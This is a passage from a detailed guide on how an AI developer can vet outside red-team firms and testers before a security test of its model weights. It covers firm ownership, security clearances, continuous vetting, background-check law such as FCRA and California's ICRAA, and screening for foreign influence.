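A rule against foreign ownership would reject a firm wholly owned by a British parent, even if the parent had no access to the firm's servers and no right to see client work. It would accept a firm that has only American shareholders but has pledged its shares to a lender controlled by the state the developer is trying to keep out. That state could take over the firm after a default.

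Ownership by a company in an allied country still carries some risk. Allied governments also spy, a foreign court may be able to demand documents from the parent company, and the parent may sell the firm. An American firm may also have a parent or be for sale, so the developer should ask it the same questions about ownership. The nationality of an ordinary tester belongs in the checks on individuals.

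### Accreditation as a tester

Ownership checks don't show whether a firm can run a dangerous test competently. RAND's SL2 benchmark calls for an accredited outside firm, and several schemes already set terms for such testers. In the UK, the Bank of England's CBEST covers attack tests on financial institutions, and CHECK covers firms that test government systems. In the EU, the TIBER-EU framework and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) cover financial institutions' "threat-led" tests, which copy real attackers' methods.

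Experience under one of these schemes is useful, but none was designed for a company whose main asset is a file that a thief could copy. A developer should ask to see the evidence behind the accreditation and find out what the scheme's operator verified and what the firm only declared.

Staff checks are the most relevant part and the easiest to misunderstand. A firm may describe its people as "vetted" when it only searched their criminal records five years ago. The developer needs to know who did the check, what it covered, when it took place, and whether it included the report writer and the IT administrator. It also needs to know whether a certificate belongs to the company or to a person, since a firm could win work by citing two certified experts and then send six other people. Professional certificates mostly show skill, which makes a test safer but is little evidence of whether the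 tester would sell the results.

References can tell the developer how the firm behaves once it is inside. The firm will choose its happiest clients as references, so the developer should ask them specific questions. Did the promised team turn up? Did anyone go beyond the agreed limits? Did the firm report its own mistakes? Did any client data end up somewhere it shouldn't have?

Insurance can pay for a crashed server or a lawsuit, but it can't recover stolen weights. The developer should check whether a policy excludes deliberate acts by staff or attacks by foreign states before relying on it, however large it is, because these cause the losses that matter most here.

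### Questions to settle before signing

The developer should get answers before it shares any design documents, because a firm that later fails the checks will already have seen them. Neither the lack of a US clearance nor a foreign shareholder should automatically disqualify a firm. Many problems can be fixed, so most of the answers in the last column involve a firm refusing to disclose or fix something.

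| Question for the firm | Evidence to request | Answer that should stop the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns 5 percent or more, directly or through funds? | Shareholder list, traced to the people or governments in control | The firm won't say who controls it, or a state the developer is defending against does |
| Who can appoint directors, veto decisions or demand company records? | List of directors; shareholder agreements | Someone with these rights could see the findings, and the firm won't block it |
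| Who could take over if the firm missed a loan payment? | Default and conversion clauses | A lender tied to a hostile state could, and the firm won't refinance |
| How much revenue comes from abroad, and does any come from foreign governments? | Percentages by country, confirmed by an accountant | The firm also works for a hostile state, or refuses to rule it out |
| What clearances and accreditations do you hold, and who checked them? | Status, date, scope and the names of the people covered | The firm has misstated any of them |
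| Where will our data be, and who can read it? | List of systems, administrators and outside providers | A parent company or unnamed supplier can read it, and the firm won't change this |
| Will you tell us about a sale or a new major investor, even after the test? | A contract term with a right to cancel and recover data | The firm refuses |

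## What a government security clearance tells a private client

Former intelligence operators often list a security clearance on their CVs, sometimes as "TS/SCI", which means Top Secret with access to sensitive compartmented information, a category for especially sensitive intelligence. A government investigates people before clearing them, but a client who sees only the CV can't tell whether the government made its decision last spring or twelve years ago, or whether it has stopped checking since.

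### From sponsor to decision

Neither individuals nor companies can apply for their own clearance. Under the contractor rule in the eCFR, a cleared company asks the government to investigate a named employee or consultant who needs classified information for a contract. The company must keep these requests to a minimum and may not use them to build "a cache of cleared employees". A red-team firm therefore can't clear its whole staff just to impress private clients.

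The applicant normally has to be a US citizen. A foreign tester with rare and urgently needed skills can occasionally get a limited authorisation for a specific contract, but it never covers Top Secret or intelligence information.

The applicant fills in the SF-86, the government questionnaire on which the SL5 draft modeled its own form. Investigators then search records, automatically where possible, and interview people when necessary. One tier of investigation covers Confidential and Secret, and a higher one covers Top Secret and SCI. Some agencies also require a polygraph.

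Officials called adjudicators judge the results against 13 guidelines known as SEAD 4, which the Security Executive Agent (2017) issued. The Director of National Intelligence holds that role. The guidelines cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- personal conduct, criminal conduct and sexual behaviour
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
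- handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities.

For each guideline, the directive lists facts that count against a person and facts that reduce the concern. The guideline on finances, for example, sets no maximum debt. Jones writes in *The 24-Month Clock*, a post on the job board for cleared staff, that someone who fell into debt after losing a job can still pass if they dealt with the debt responsibly.

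Adjudicators weigh favourable and unfavourable information about a person. DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) describes a favourable decision as a finding that the person is "an acceptable security risk", which is a weaker conclusion than that the person is trustworthy. Officials may have found a serious problem and accepted it because it was old enough or small enough. A private client won't hear about the problem or the reasoning.

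Several of the guidelines matter a lot for a red team. A tester who once took a former employer's files, or broke into a system without permission, would raise concerns under the guidelines on protected information and the use of technology. Others, such as the standards on past drug use, matter less to a private client. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a LawAI report on how the government could bring in AI specialists during a crisis, warns that these standards may exclude or discourage some specialists, especially from Silicon Valley. As with a firm, the lack of a clearance is weak evidence against a tester, who may be foreign or have decided not to apply.

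### Eligibility, access and need to know

An adjudicator decides only whether a person is eligible. Before that person can read a classified document, the contractor rule also requires a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning a task that requires the information in it. Access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) requires a further decision by the authority responsible for it.

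Suppose an operator at the red-team firm is eligible for Top Secret information but spends the whole year testing banks. The operator has no need to know anything classified, and so has no access to it, but could still truthfully say "I have a clearance".

The non-disclosure agreement that clearance holders sign is with the US government and covers only classified information, so the developer needs its own agreement with each tester. The developer should also adopt the government's need-to-know rule, under which a Top Secret clearance alone doesn't entitle someone to read a file. A social-engineering specialist, for example, doesn't need to know where every copy of the model weights is stored.

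### How long a decision takes

The figures below come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of reforming the vetting system.

| Measure | Tier that covers Secret | Tier that covers Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, average of all cases, April to June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days |
| Investigation, fastest 90 percent, same months | 49 days | 67 days |
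| Whole process, fastest 90 percent, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Target for the whole process | 40 days | 75 days |

The average lower-tier investigation takes as long as the eight-week red-team job, and the decision comes after that. Investigations have become faster over the past year, but DCSA's open cases rose from about 101,000 to 121,000 between the first and second quarters of 2026, and the council expects this could slow investigations again.

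These averages mix clearances with other government vetting, so they are only a rough guide to how long a tester would wait. LawAI gives longer times of several months for Secret and six months to more than a year for Top Secret with SCI. Another reason for caution is that *Personnel Security Clearances*, a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), found inaccurate or incomplete statistics for eight of the government's reporting requirements on clearances.

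An applicant with no adverse information on record may get temporary eligibility sooner. It lasts up to a year unless the agency extends it, and the person cannot appeal if the government withdraws it. A CV might not mention that a clearance was temporary.

AI may shorten parts of the process. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, June 2026) reports remarks by Mark Nehmer of DCSA, who said the agency was trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and bring them to a human. That could save analysts a lot of time, but "months to hours" describes only parts of the work, and official figures for the same month show that investigations still took weeks or months. The agency has also been slow to get new technology. According to GAO, an executive order gave the Pentagon the job of building new vetting systems in 2016. Ten years later, the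 Performance Accountability Council still lists delivering the remaining features among DCSA's priorities.

### Monitoring after approval

Until recently, the government reinvestigated cleared people every few years. DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers check cleared people's criminal, terrorism, financial and public records for new information. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), contractors' cleared staff must also submit a new questionnaire every five years.

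The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* describes an early case in which DCSA received an alert, one day after the incident, about an arrest warrant for attempted murder. The team confirmed it and told the person's security manager and the police. Under the old system, officials might not have found out for years.

Most alerts are probably less dramatic and take longer to settle. ExecutiveGov reported that about 948,000 people in industry were enrolled by September 2026, roughly a quarter of everyone in the system. Industry representatives complained that unresolved alerts were stopping some employees from moving to new jobs or programmes, and DCSA said it had trouble reaching some of the people concerned. A tester may therefore have a valid clearance while an alert is still open.

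The Performance Accountability Council rates the government's progress on managing personnel risk as "poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late. Even so, a company can't easily match this monitoring, which is the part of a clearance a private client would most want.

### British SC and DV

In the United Kingdom, testers are most likely to mention Security Check (SC) or Developed Vetting (DV). SC is the usual level for regular access to Secret material and relies mostly on records, including criminal, credit and Security Service files. DV is for regular access to Top Secret material and adds a long personal interview, a closer look at the person's finances, and enquiries with people who know them.

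British SC clearance is roughly comparable to US Secret, and DV to Top Secret, although a clearance from one country does not make the holder eligible in the other. British applicants, like American ones, need a sponsor. A developer should ask testers from either country for the clearance's level, its date, and which organisation sponsors it now.

### What a private developer can find out

A developer can't request a US clearance for a red-team firm's employee, because even a cleared company can request clearances only for its own employees and consultants. The rule treats a consultant as an employee of the company that hires them, so a cleared developer could request a clearance for a self-employed tester, but only if a classified contract required it.

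Another part of the eCFR describes a Department of Homeland Security programme that lets private companies running critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants, have cleared employees. A developer could ask whether it qualifies, but the programme would probably be more useful for clearing the developer's own head of security than for vetting an outside team.

The developer usually can't look up a tester's clearance. Most contractors' records are in the Defense Information System for Security (DISS), and the intelligence agencies keep theirs in a separate database called Scattered Castles. Security officers at agencies and cleared companies use these systems, but ordinary companies have no access. If the developer is itself a cleared contractor, its security officer may be able to open DISS, but should ask the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) before using it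 to check someone for a private job.

The best substitute for checking a tester's clearance directly is a signed statement from the red-team firm's security officer, made with the tester's consent. It should give the level of eligibility, the date of the decision, and whether the tester is currently enrolled in continuous vetting. If the firm has no facility clearance, it has no such officer and is also relying on CVs.

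Testers can sometimes provide evidence themselves. In March, DCSA launched a website where people can follow the progress of their own vetting (DCSA, 2026). It mainly tracks applications, so it may not help a tester who was cleared years ago. Because a screenshot is easy to fake, a developer that wants to see the page should ask the tester to log in during a video call.

The developer will not get the investigation file from anyone outside the government. The red-team firm's security officer may read an employee's SF-86, the clearance questionnaire, only to check that it is complete, and may not share it with colleagues or use it for anything else. A project manager who vouches for an employee by claiming to have seen his file has either broken this rule or exaggerated.

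A private client won't automatically learn that the government has denied, suspended or revoked someone's eligibility for a clearance. The government tells the employer, which must immediately cut off the person's access to classified information. If the person works at a government site, the employer must also tell the government customer. The rule includes no requirement to tell private customers. A firm could take a team lead with a suspended clearance off a Pentagon contract and keep them on an AI developer's test without telling the developer.

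The contract should require the firm to tell the developer within a day if the government takes any of these steps or if a tester drops out of continuous vetting. The firm doesn't need to give the reason, which it may not know. The developer can then pause the tester's access while it decides what to do. Since the tester may have done nothing wrong, the contract should let the developer replace them without accusing them of anything.

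### When a tester leaves government work

Continuous vetting depends on a sponsor. DCSA's *Industry Enrollment Guidance* requires each person enrolled through the Pentagon to have an "owning" security office. For a contractor, that office is normally part of the employer, so a person who leaves the employer loses it.

Under the current rule, which took effect on April 2, 2026, monitoring continues for 45 days after the person loses a security office (DCSA, *Continuous Vetting updates with DISS release 14.5*, 2026). If no other office takes over, the status changes to "unenrolled", but the person normally stays eligible. Agencies outside the Pentagon did not have to change anything, though DCSA said the same grace period might apply to them later.

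For example, an operator might leave a military cyber unit on March 1 and join a red-team firm that does no classified work. Automated checks would end on April 15. If the firm sent the operator to an AI developer in September, the operator could still truthfully claim to be eligible for Top Secret information, even though nobody in government had checked for arrests, debts or anything else in five months. If the operator had joined a firm with a classified contract that required their clearance, the checks could have continued without a break.

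Eligibility also stops being usable at some point, and people in the industry often give the limit as 24 months. Jones traces that number to a Pentagon manual that a federal regulation replaced on February 24, 2021. The regulation sets no fixed period. An employer can give someone access again after a gap if the person is still eligible and the earlier investigation is both current and thorough enough for the job. If the person lost eligibility during the gap, the government has to make a new decision.

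According to Jones's summary of a directive called SEAD 7, agencies should normally accept one another's clearance decisions within five working days if the investigation is less than seven years old. An agency that accepts an older investigation has to start a new one immediately. ClearanceJobsBlog, a trade publication, reports that under the current reforms, someone who has been out of continuous vetting for less than 36 months (previously 24) can return after filling in a new questionnaire and giving fingerprints, if these raise no concerns. Both accounts are second-hand, so a tester who needs the clearance for government work should check with a security officer.

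A private client has less reason to care about the time limits for reinstating a clearance, because they determine how much paperwork a future government employer would face. A tester who left a cleared job 30 months ago may be easy to reinstate but has had no official checks since then.

### Reading "cleared" on a CV

The word can describe at least six situations, and some of the people who use it may not know which one applies to them.

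| What "cleared" may mean | What the government is doing now | How the developer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, with access for current work | Monitoring the person | The firm's security officer confirms the level, the access and the enrolment |
| Eligible, without access | Monitoring the person if a security office still sponsors them | The officer confirms enrolment but can name no current classified work |
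| Eligible but unenrolled | Nothing | The person left their last cleared job more than 45 days ago and no office has taken over |
| Temporarily eligible | Finishing the investigation | The officer can say whether the decision is final |
| Lapsed | Nothing; a return would need a new decision | The person left years ago, and no security officer can confirm that they are still eligible |
| Investigated but never cleared | Nothing | The person can give a date for the investigation but not for a favourable decision |

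The last row includes people who passed a different kind of check. RAND explains in a guide for applicants that the US government decides separately whether someone is suitable for a job, eligible for a position of public trust, and eligible for a security clearance, so a "public trust clearance" on a CV is not a security clearance.

Former intelligence officers, whom red-team firms particularly like to hire, are the hardest to place in the table. DCSA acknowledges that DISS does not always show when an intelligence agency has enrolled someone in continuous vetting, and agencies do not yet recognise one another's enrolments. If the firm's security officer finds no enrolment in DISS for a tester who recently left an intelligence agency, that doesn't prove the clearance has lapsed. The officer may have to ask the agency, which could take longer than the developer is willing to wait.

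The developer can settle most cases by asking each tester which organisation last sponsored their clearance, when they left it, and when they last filled in an SF-86 or its replacement. Someone with a current clearance should be able to answer easily without revealing anything classified. If the tester says what year monitoring stopped, the developer knows which years its own checks need to cover.

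### Help under NSPM-11

A developer would get much more from the government if it could submit six names and receive an answer about each. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, makes some help of this kind possible. It directed the secretaries of war and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure advanced AI. They had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to do this through the NSA's AI Security Center.

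The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with joint red-team exercises, shared threat intelligence and better security for data centres, so the agencies could meet the deadline without vetting anyone. The memorandum gives companies no right to demand help, and it does not specify whether vetting would cover a developer's contractors or what the government would tell the developer about the results.

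Before it plans a test, a developer that wants to use the memorandum should ask the AI Security Center whether the government will check an outside firm's staff, including the report writer and the IT administrator, and how long that takes. It should also ask whether "no concerns" means that officials investigated the person or only that they found no matching name in a database. Joint exercises might be an easier way to get help, since government testers should already have clearances and security offices that monitor them.

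The Pentagon is trying to make clearances easier for new companies to get. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, September 2026) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, planned to test a new type of contract for startups. If it works, more young red-team firms may have cleared staff, along with security officers who can confirm the clearances. The plan would help only firms that want defence work, since it concerns companies that sell to the Pentagon.

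### Two proposals in Congress

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), proposed in June 2026 by a House member from Texas, would have the Pentagon write guidance on insider threats for contractors that develop, maintain or run AI systems for it. The Pentagon would have 180 days to publish the guidance and a year to assess the risks and update it. The guidance would identify which jobs and systems need extra protection and would cover vetting, access controls and monitoring. The amendment explicitly does not require contractors to follow any of it. Jackson submitted the amendment to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House may debate, so submission does not mean that the House has adopted it.

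Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, went further by proposing the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. The bill had not become law when Vincent (2026) described it on October 8 in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. Several developers might qualify, since the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies in 2025.

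The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations. Covered companies would then have to report their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and any suspected serious incidents. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident such as a theft of weights.

The bill would send information from developers to the Pentagon, so it wouldn't directly help a developer find out whether a tester's clearance is current. But depending on how the Pentagon wrote the regulations, a tester who reached the weights during an exercise might belong on the list of people with access, and a stolen red-team report might count as a serious incident. A developer would then need accurate records of what each outsider had seen.

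## Background checks a developer can lawfully run itself

If the government won't vet the testers, the developer, the red-team firm or an investigator one of them hires has to do it. This vetting mostly means comparing a tester's account of their life with records and other people's recollections. It catches many lies about the past, but it is much weaker against a false history prepared by a foreign intelligence service, because the best evidence that such a history is false is in government files.

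### What each check can find

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | Government sources out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Forged documents; a face that doesn't match | A genuine passport in a false name | Passport-office, visa and border records |
| Jobs and education | Invented degrees, hidden employers, gaps | Work under cover; undeclared side jobs | Intelligence agencies' personnel files; most tax records |
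| Criminal and civil records | Convictions, lawsuits, unpaid judgments | Courts nobody searched; many foreign cases | Direct searches of the FBI's criminal databases |
| Finances | Bankruptcy, missed payments, heavy debts | Cash, foreign accounts, secret income | Banks' reports of suspicious transactions |
| References | Grudges, broken rules, carelessness with secrets | Whatever the referee doesn't know or won't say | Interviews from past clearance investigations |
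| Interview | Inconsistent answers; undeclared ties | A practised liar | Intelligence reports to test the answers against |
| Periodic recheck | New arrests, debts or jobs | Recruitment that leaves no record | Continuous-vetting alerts; terrorism watchlists |

Government vetting also draws on commercial and social-media data, according to a summary of the law by PolicyRisk, and a company can buy or look up much of that itself.

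Former intelligence operators can be unusually hard to check. An agency may confirm only their dates of employment, or nothing at all if they worked under cover, so the developer may have only the tester's word for ten years of a CV. The developer shouldn't press for classified details. It can ask the tester to name a former colleague who has left government as a reference, and find that person's phone number itself instead of using one the tester supplies.

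No single database open to private investigators covers every American court, so they usually search court records in the places where the tester has lived. Under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), a screening agency generally can't report a conviction more than seven years after the judgment, release or parole, according to *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide to the state's employment rules. A California report may therefore omit a computer fraud conviction if the tester finished the sentence nine years ago.

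California also lets employers use credit reports only in certain situations, including for jobs with access to trade secrets, which probably covers a red team. Seyfarth Shaw notes that the company must tell the person which situation applies. Under *Civil Code section 1785.20.5*, the person gets a free copy of the report at the same time as the company. A credit report shows debts but not income, so an operator paid in cryptocurrency by a foreign service may still have an excellent credit score.

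Testers, like firms, choose referees who like them, so a past client's head of security whom the tester didn't name may be more useful.

The interviewer should read the tester's disclosure form beforehand and ask about anything the records contradict. The form shouldn't copy every question on the government's SF-86 because, for example, an employer that asks about mental health before making a job offer could break disability law.

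A developer may need new paperwork each time it repeats a background check. According to a bill in the California Legislature (2019), the state's rules on notice and permission differ from the federal ones. The cautious course is to get a new signature for every new report.

### A clean record that belonged to someone else

In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise scams, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. The applicant had stolen an American's identity and passed four video interviews. The photo on file was a stock picture altered with AI. The background check found nothing wrong. After KnowBe4 sent out a laptop, the new hire started loading malware onto it, and the security team isolated the machine in about half an hour. The company said it lost no data.

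The background check had described the American accurately. Nobody had established that the American was the person on the call.

A developer with six testers can meet each one in person. A member of its security staff can examine the passport, compare it with the tester's face, and check that the same person arrives on the first morning. The developer should hand equipment directly to the tester rather than ship it to an address the tester provides. This would probably have stopped the KnowBe4 applicant, though not an agent whose government issued a real passport in a false name. The firm should do the same for its report writer and IT administrator, whom it may have hired over video.

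### Permission, copies and a $10,000 penalty

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies when a company buys a report on someone from a business that compiles such reports. To use the report in an employment decision, the company must notify the person in a standalone document and get their written permission. Before rejecting the person because of the report, the company must give them a copy.

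ICRAA imposes more requirements on reports about a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or "mode of living", which describes most of what a security investigator would look for. California's *Civil Code section 1786.16* requires the notice to name the investigating agency and describe the nature and scope of the investigation. The person can tick a box to receive a copy, and the company then has three business days to send it. Elsewhere in the United States, people can usually insist on seeing a report only if it counts against them, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023). The California duties do not apply if an employer orders the report because it already suspects the person of misconduct.

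Mistakes are expensive. In the California Court of Appeal's *Parsonage v. Wal-Mart Associates, Inc* (2026), a job applicant sued because Wal-Mart's notice listed six agencies that might investigate her instead of the one that did. The court held that she could seek $10,000 even though she got the job, because ICRAA sets that sum as a minimum and requires no proof of harm. ICRAA also provides for legal fees, and for punitive damages if the violation is wilful or grossly negligent. The Supreme Court of California declined to review the case, though two justices voted to take it, according to its *Results from the petition conference of 4/29/2026* (2026). If a developer used a similar form for all eleven people on the invented engagement, and ICRAA applied to each of them, it could owe $110,000 before legal fees.

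Each law requires a standalone notice, so the developer needs two forms. According to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*, the developer can give them out with other hiring papers, at least under the federal rule.

### When the tester works for another company

Both laws depend on whether a report serves "employment purposes", and the testers aren't the developer's employees. The Federal Trade Commission reads the federal phrase broadly enough to cover, for example, a trucking company's checks on drivers who own their trucks. Courts in Iowa, Ohio and Wisconsin have disagreed with that reading, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Are You Background Checking Your Contractors*, and Maurer (2019) reports a similar ruling in Georgia. Those disputes concerned independent contractors. A tester on the red-team firm's payroll is the firm's employee, so it's riskier for the developer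 to assume that the law doesn't apply.

In California, a developer that proved it wasn't acting as an employer might also prove that it had no right to order the report. ICRAA, in the text published by FindLaw, defines employment purposes as evaluating someone for employment, promotion, reassignment or retention "as an employee". It also allows only companies with a purpose on its list to order a report, and employment is the only listed purpose that plausibly fits a red team.

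The simplest solution is for the red-team firm to order reports on its own staff, since it is plainly their employer.

| Who does the check | Rules to follow | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| The firm, through an agency | FCRA and, in California, ICRAA | The firm; the tester; the developer gets a signed summary |
| The developer, through an agency | Unsettled; follow both laws and get legal advice | The developer; the tester |
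| The developer's own staff | ICRAA's rule on public records; other privacy and employment law | The developer; the tester gets copies of court and similar records |

The summary should list what the investigator checked, when, and whether anything remains unresolved. If the developer needs the full report, the firm should get the tester's written agreement and name the person who will read it. Testers can find out where their information went because the California Civil Code requires an agency to identify everyone who received an employment report in the past three years.

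A developer that uses its own investigators avoids ICRAA's main duties, which apply to reports from paid agencies. *Civil Code section 1786.53* still requires it to give the tester copies of records such as convictions and lawsuits within seven days, unless the tester waives that right. If the developer rejects the tester because of a record, it must provide the copy even if the tester signed a waiver. In-house investigators must also follow California's separate rules on criminal history, according to CalChamber's *Obtaining a Background Check and Investigation by Employers*.

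### Lie detectors

The U.S. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* bars most private employers from requiring or even requesting a lie-detector test, so a developer generally can't add one to its own vetting, even for former intelligence operators who may be used to polygraphs.

A red-team firm sells simulated attacks, so it probably doesn't qualify for the exemption that lets security companies give job applicants polygraph tests. The exemption mentions protecting "proprietary information", but the U.S. Code's *Sec. 2006* (2024) limits it to businesses that mainly supply armoured-car crews, alarm specialists or security guards, and to applicants who would do the protecting. The government may give some contractors' staff lie-detector tests for counterintelligence, but the regulation in J. J. Keller's *§801.11 Exemption for national defense and security* (2023) does not let the contractors run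 these tests themselves.

An employer can request a polygraph after a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, if the employee had access to the stolen property and the employer has a reasonable suspicion and puts its grounds in writing. Even then, it can't dismiss someone over the result or a refusal without other evidence, according to J. J. Keller (2022). The developer also can't avoid the polygraph ban through its contract with the firm, because U.S. law lets people waive these rights only when they settle a case.

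### Citizenship and national origin

A "US citizens only" hiring rule may be unlawful. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with more than three staff from refusing to hire or dismissing citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status. The Act makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship, but not where only a private developer's own security policy does. People on temporary work visas don't have this protection.

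Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits national-origin discrimination in job assignments as well as hiring. A red-team firm that removes a Chinese-born American from a job because the client is nervous about China can't use the client's preference as a defense. The client may also be liable if it shares control over the work or interferes with the person's employment. The act's national-security exception applies only to jobs on which a statute or executive order imposes a security requirement.

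A developer can ask about conduct and obligations, such as who else pays the tester, as long as it asks everyone the same questions. Export-control law sometimes makes nationality relevant, and those cases need separate legal advice.

### Britain and the European Union

In Europe, a signed consent form may not be a valid legal basis for a check under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or Britain's version of it, because someone who needs the work can't freely refuse. The company needs another one and should collect no more than the job justifies. Private companies can process criminal records only where national law allows it, so the rules vary across the EU. In England and Wales, a basic official check is available for any job and shows unspent convictions, but more detailed checks are reserved for listed roles. People can also ask to see the data a company holds on them, though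 Britain exempts confidential references. A developer that moved its vetting from San Francisco to London would therefore still have to show testers much of what it found if they asked.

### Should a suspected spy get a copy?

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer and co-founder of the 2430 Group, which helps companies resist economic espionage, wants Congress to override ICRAA. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, argued that the law in effect prevents counterintelligence assessments, because an assessment is "not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He also asked Congress to give technology companies federal authority to check their employees for foreign ownership, control or influence.

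His worry is reasonable. A copy of the report would show a foreign service which of its agent's real ties the investigators had found and which parts of the cover story had held up. The service could then prepare the next applicant better. ICRAA lets agencies keep their sources confidential, but a court can order disclosure if the person sues.

"Prevents" is too strong, though. The law lets companies commission assessments if they give notice, get permission and supply a copy on request. It exempts investigations of people the employer already suspects. A developer whose own staff analyse a tester's foreign ties doesn't owe the tester a copy, at least on a plain reading of ICRAA. This favours large companies that can afford such staff, so Lyons's case is stronger for small ones. He gave the committee no example of an assessment the law had stopped.

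California has good reasons for showing people their reports. The Wal-Mart applicant's report said she had been convicted of driving a commercial vehicle on a suspended licence. The vehicle was not commercial, which could matter to an employer hiring drivers. The California Court of Appeal observed that people who never see a false report may never learn why they didn't get a job. It also cited lawmakers' concern that bad reports deprive employers of honest workers. In 1975 the minimum award was $300. Legislators raised it to $2,500 in 1998, partly because they thought $300 was too little to encourage accuracy. They raised it to $10,000 in 2001, when they were also worried about identity theft.

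An error in a counterintelligence report could do far more damage. If an investigator confuses a tester with someone of the same name who worked for a Chinese military laboratory, the tester loses the job, and perhaps the next one when another client hears of it, and can't correct the mistake because nobody will say what it is. California's *Section 1786.29* (2011) required agencies to warn on the first page of each report that identity theft can attach false information to the wrong person.

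In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, July 2026), Khawam and Schnabel proposed two solutions. The government could do the sensitive part of the vetting under NSPM-11, keep the evidence, and send the developer only a recommendation. Alternatively, Congress could override the relevant procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave the rest of the law unchanged.

The first idea protects sources best and gives the developer evidence that no private investigator could collect. But it depends on help that no company can demand, and a "not recommended" without reasons is hard for the developer or the tester to challenge. When the government refuses someone a clearance, it normally gives them written reasons and a chance to appeal. A tester should have something similar, even if the reasons have to be vague.

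The narrow override would help companies that the government doesn't help, and it is easier to justify than a general exemption for the technology industry. Congress could narrow it further by requiring developers to share facts such as addresses, jobs, degrees and court cases, and letting them withhold only the analysis of those facts. The tester already knows the facts and is best placed to correct them, so there is little reason to hide them.

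### When the test can't wait for the checks

Even when a test is urgent, perhaps because a new model is about to go into use or an intruder has just got in, the developer can meet each tester, confirm their current job and get the legal notices signed within a day or two. Court searches and references take longer, and rushing the forms risks the $10,000 claims.

While their checks are pending, testers can attack from outside with no documents or accounts, as a stranger would. They may find serious flaws this way, but they won't be shown the whole route to the weights at the start. One person whose checks are complete should collect everyone's notes and not circulate them. Thiergart and colleagues require that anyone without the top internal clearance be escorted continuously in the most secure areas and have all their activity logged. Testers can't attempt to enter the building covertly with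 an escort, so that part of the test has to wait.

The contract should set a deadline for completing every check and require the removal of anyone whose checks are unfinished by then. If a bad result arrives after a tester has started work, the developer should immediately cancel the tester's credentials, change any passwords they collected, and prioritize fixing the weaknesses they saw.

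## Screening individual testers for foreign influence

Court records and credit reports show what a tester has already done, but much less about whether a foreign government could get the tester to do something new. An investigator assesses that risk by looking for relatives abroad whom a state could threaten or reward, foreign income or property, undisclosed work for a foreign state, and contact with its agents.

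A foreign government can threaten a tester's relatives or property abroad, even if the tester has done nothing wrong. Undisclosed work is more worrying because the tester chose both to do it and to hide it. Contact with a foreign agent may be innocent, since few recruiters reveal that they work for an intelligence service.

A private investigator depends heavily on the tester's own answers. Lyons, a former CIA officer, told senators that no law requires people to disclose membership in a foreign government's talent-recruitment programme. A company can therefore hire someone without learning that a body linked to the Chinese military pays them a second salary.

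### The government's guidelines on foreign ties

Three of the 13 guidelines in SEAD 4, the US standard for clearance decisions, deal with foreign ties. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints them in full, and the table gives the main points.

| Guideline | Facts that count against a person | Facts that reduce the concern |
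|---|---|---|
| A: Allegiance to the United States | Taking part in or supporting espionage, sabotage, terrorism or sedition; associating with people who do | The person didn't know the group's unlawful aims and left on learning them; the involvement was brief and out of curiosity, or long ago |
| B: Foreign influence | Contact with foreign relatives, friends or colleagues that raises the risk of pressure; sharing a home with someone who raises it; substantial foreign property or business; unreported foreign ties; unauthorised contact with a foreign intelligence service | The relative's country and job make a conflict unlikely; contact is casual and rare; ties to the United States are much deeper; the person promptly reported approaches; the property is too minor to use as leverage |
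| C: Foreign preference | Hiding a foreign passport; seeking a job in a foreign government or military; serving foreign interests against those of the United States; acquiring another citizenship | The citizenship came from birth or parents; US law or the person's agency allowed the activity; the country poses little risk |

Guideline A states, "There is no positive test for allegiance." Officials can look only for signs of disloyalty, which a trained agent would avoid leaving, so a clean result is weak evidence of loyalty.

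Guideline B, on foreign influence, mostly concerns what other people could do to someone, while guideline C, on foreign preference, concerns what the person has chosen to do. A loyal person can therefore fail B. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02253*, for example, Foreman (2026), an administrative judge for the Pentagon, found nothing disqualifying under C but found that the applicant had not resolved the concerns under B.

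When SEAD 4 replaced the older clearance guidelines in 2017, the only major change was to the foreign preference guideline, according to ClearanceJobs (2017). Holding another citizenship, or using its rights, no longer disqualifies applicants unless it conflicts with US interests or they try to conceal it.

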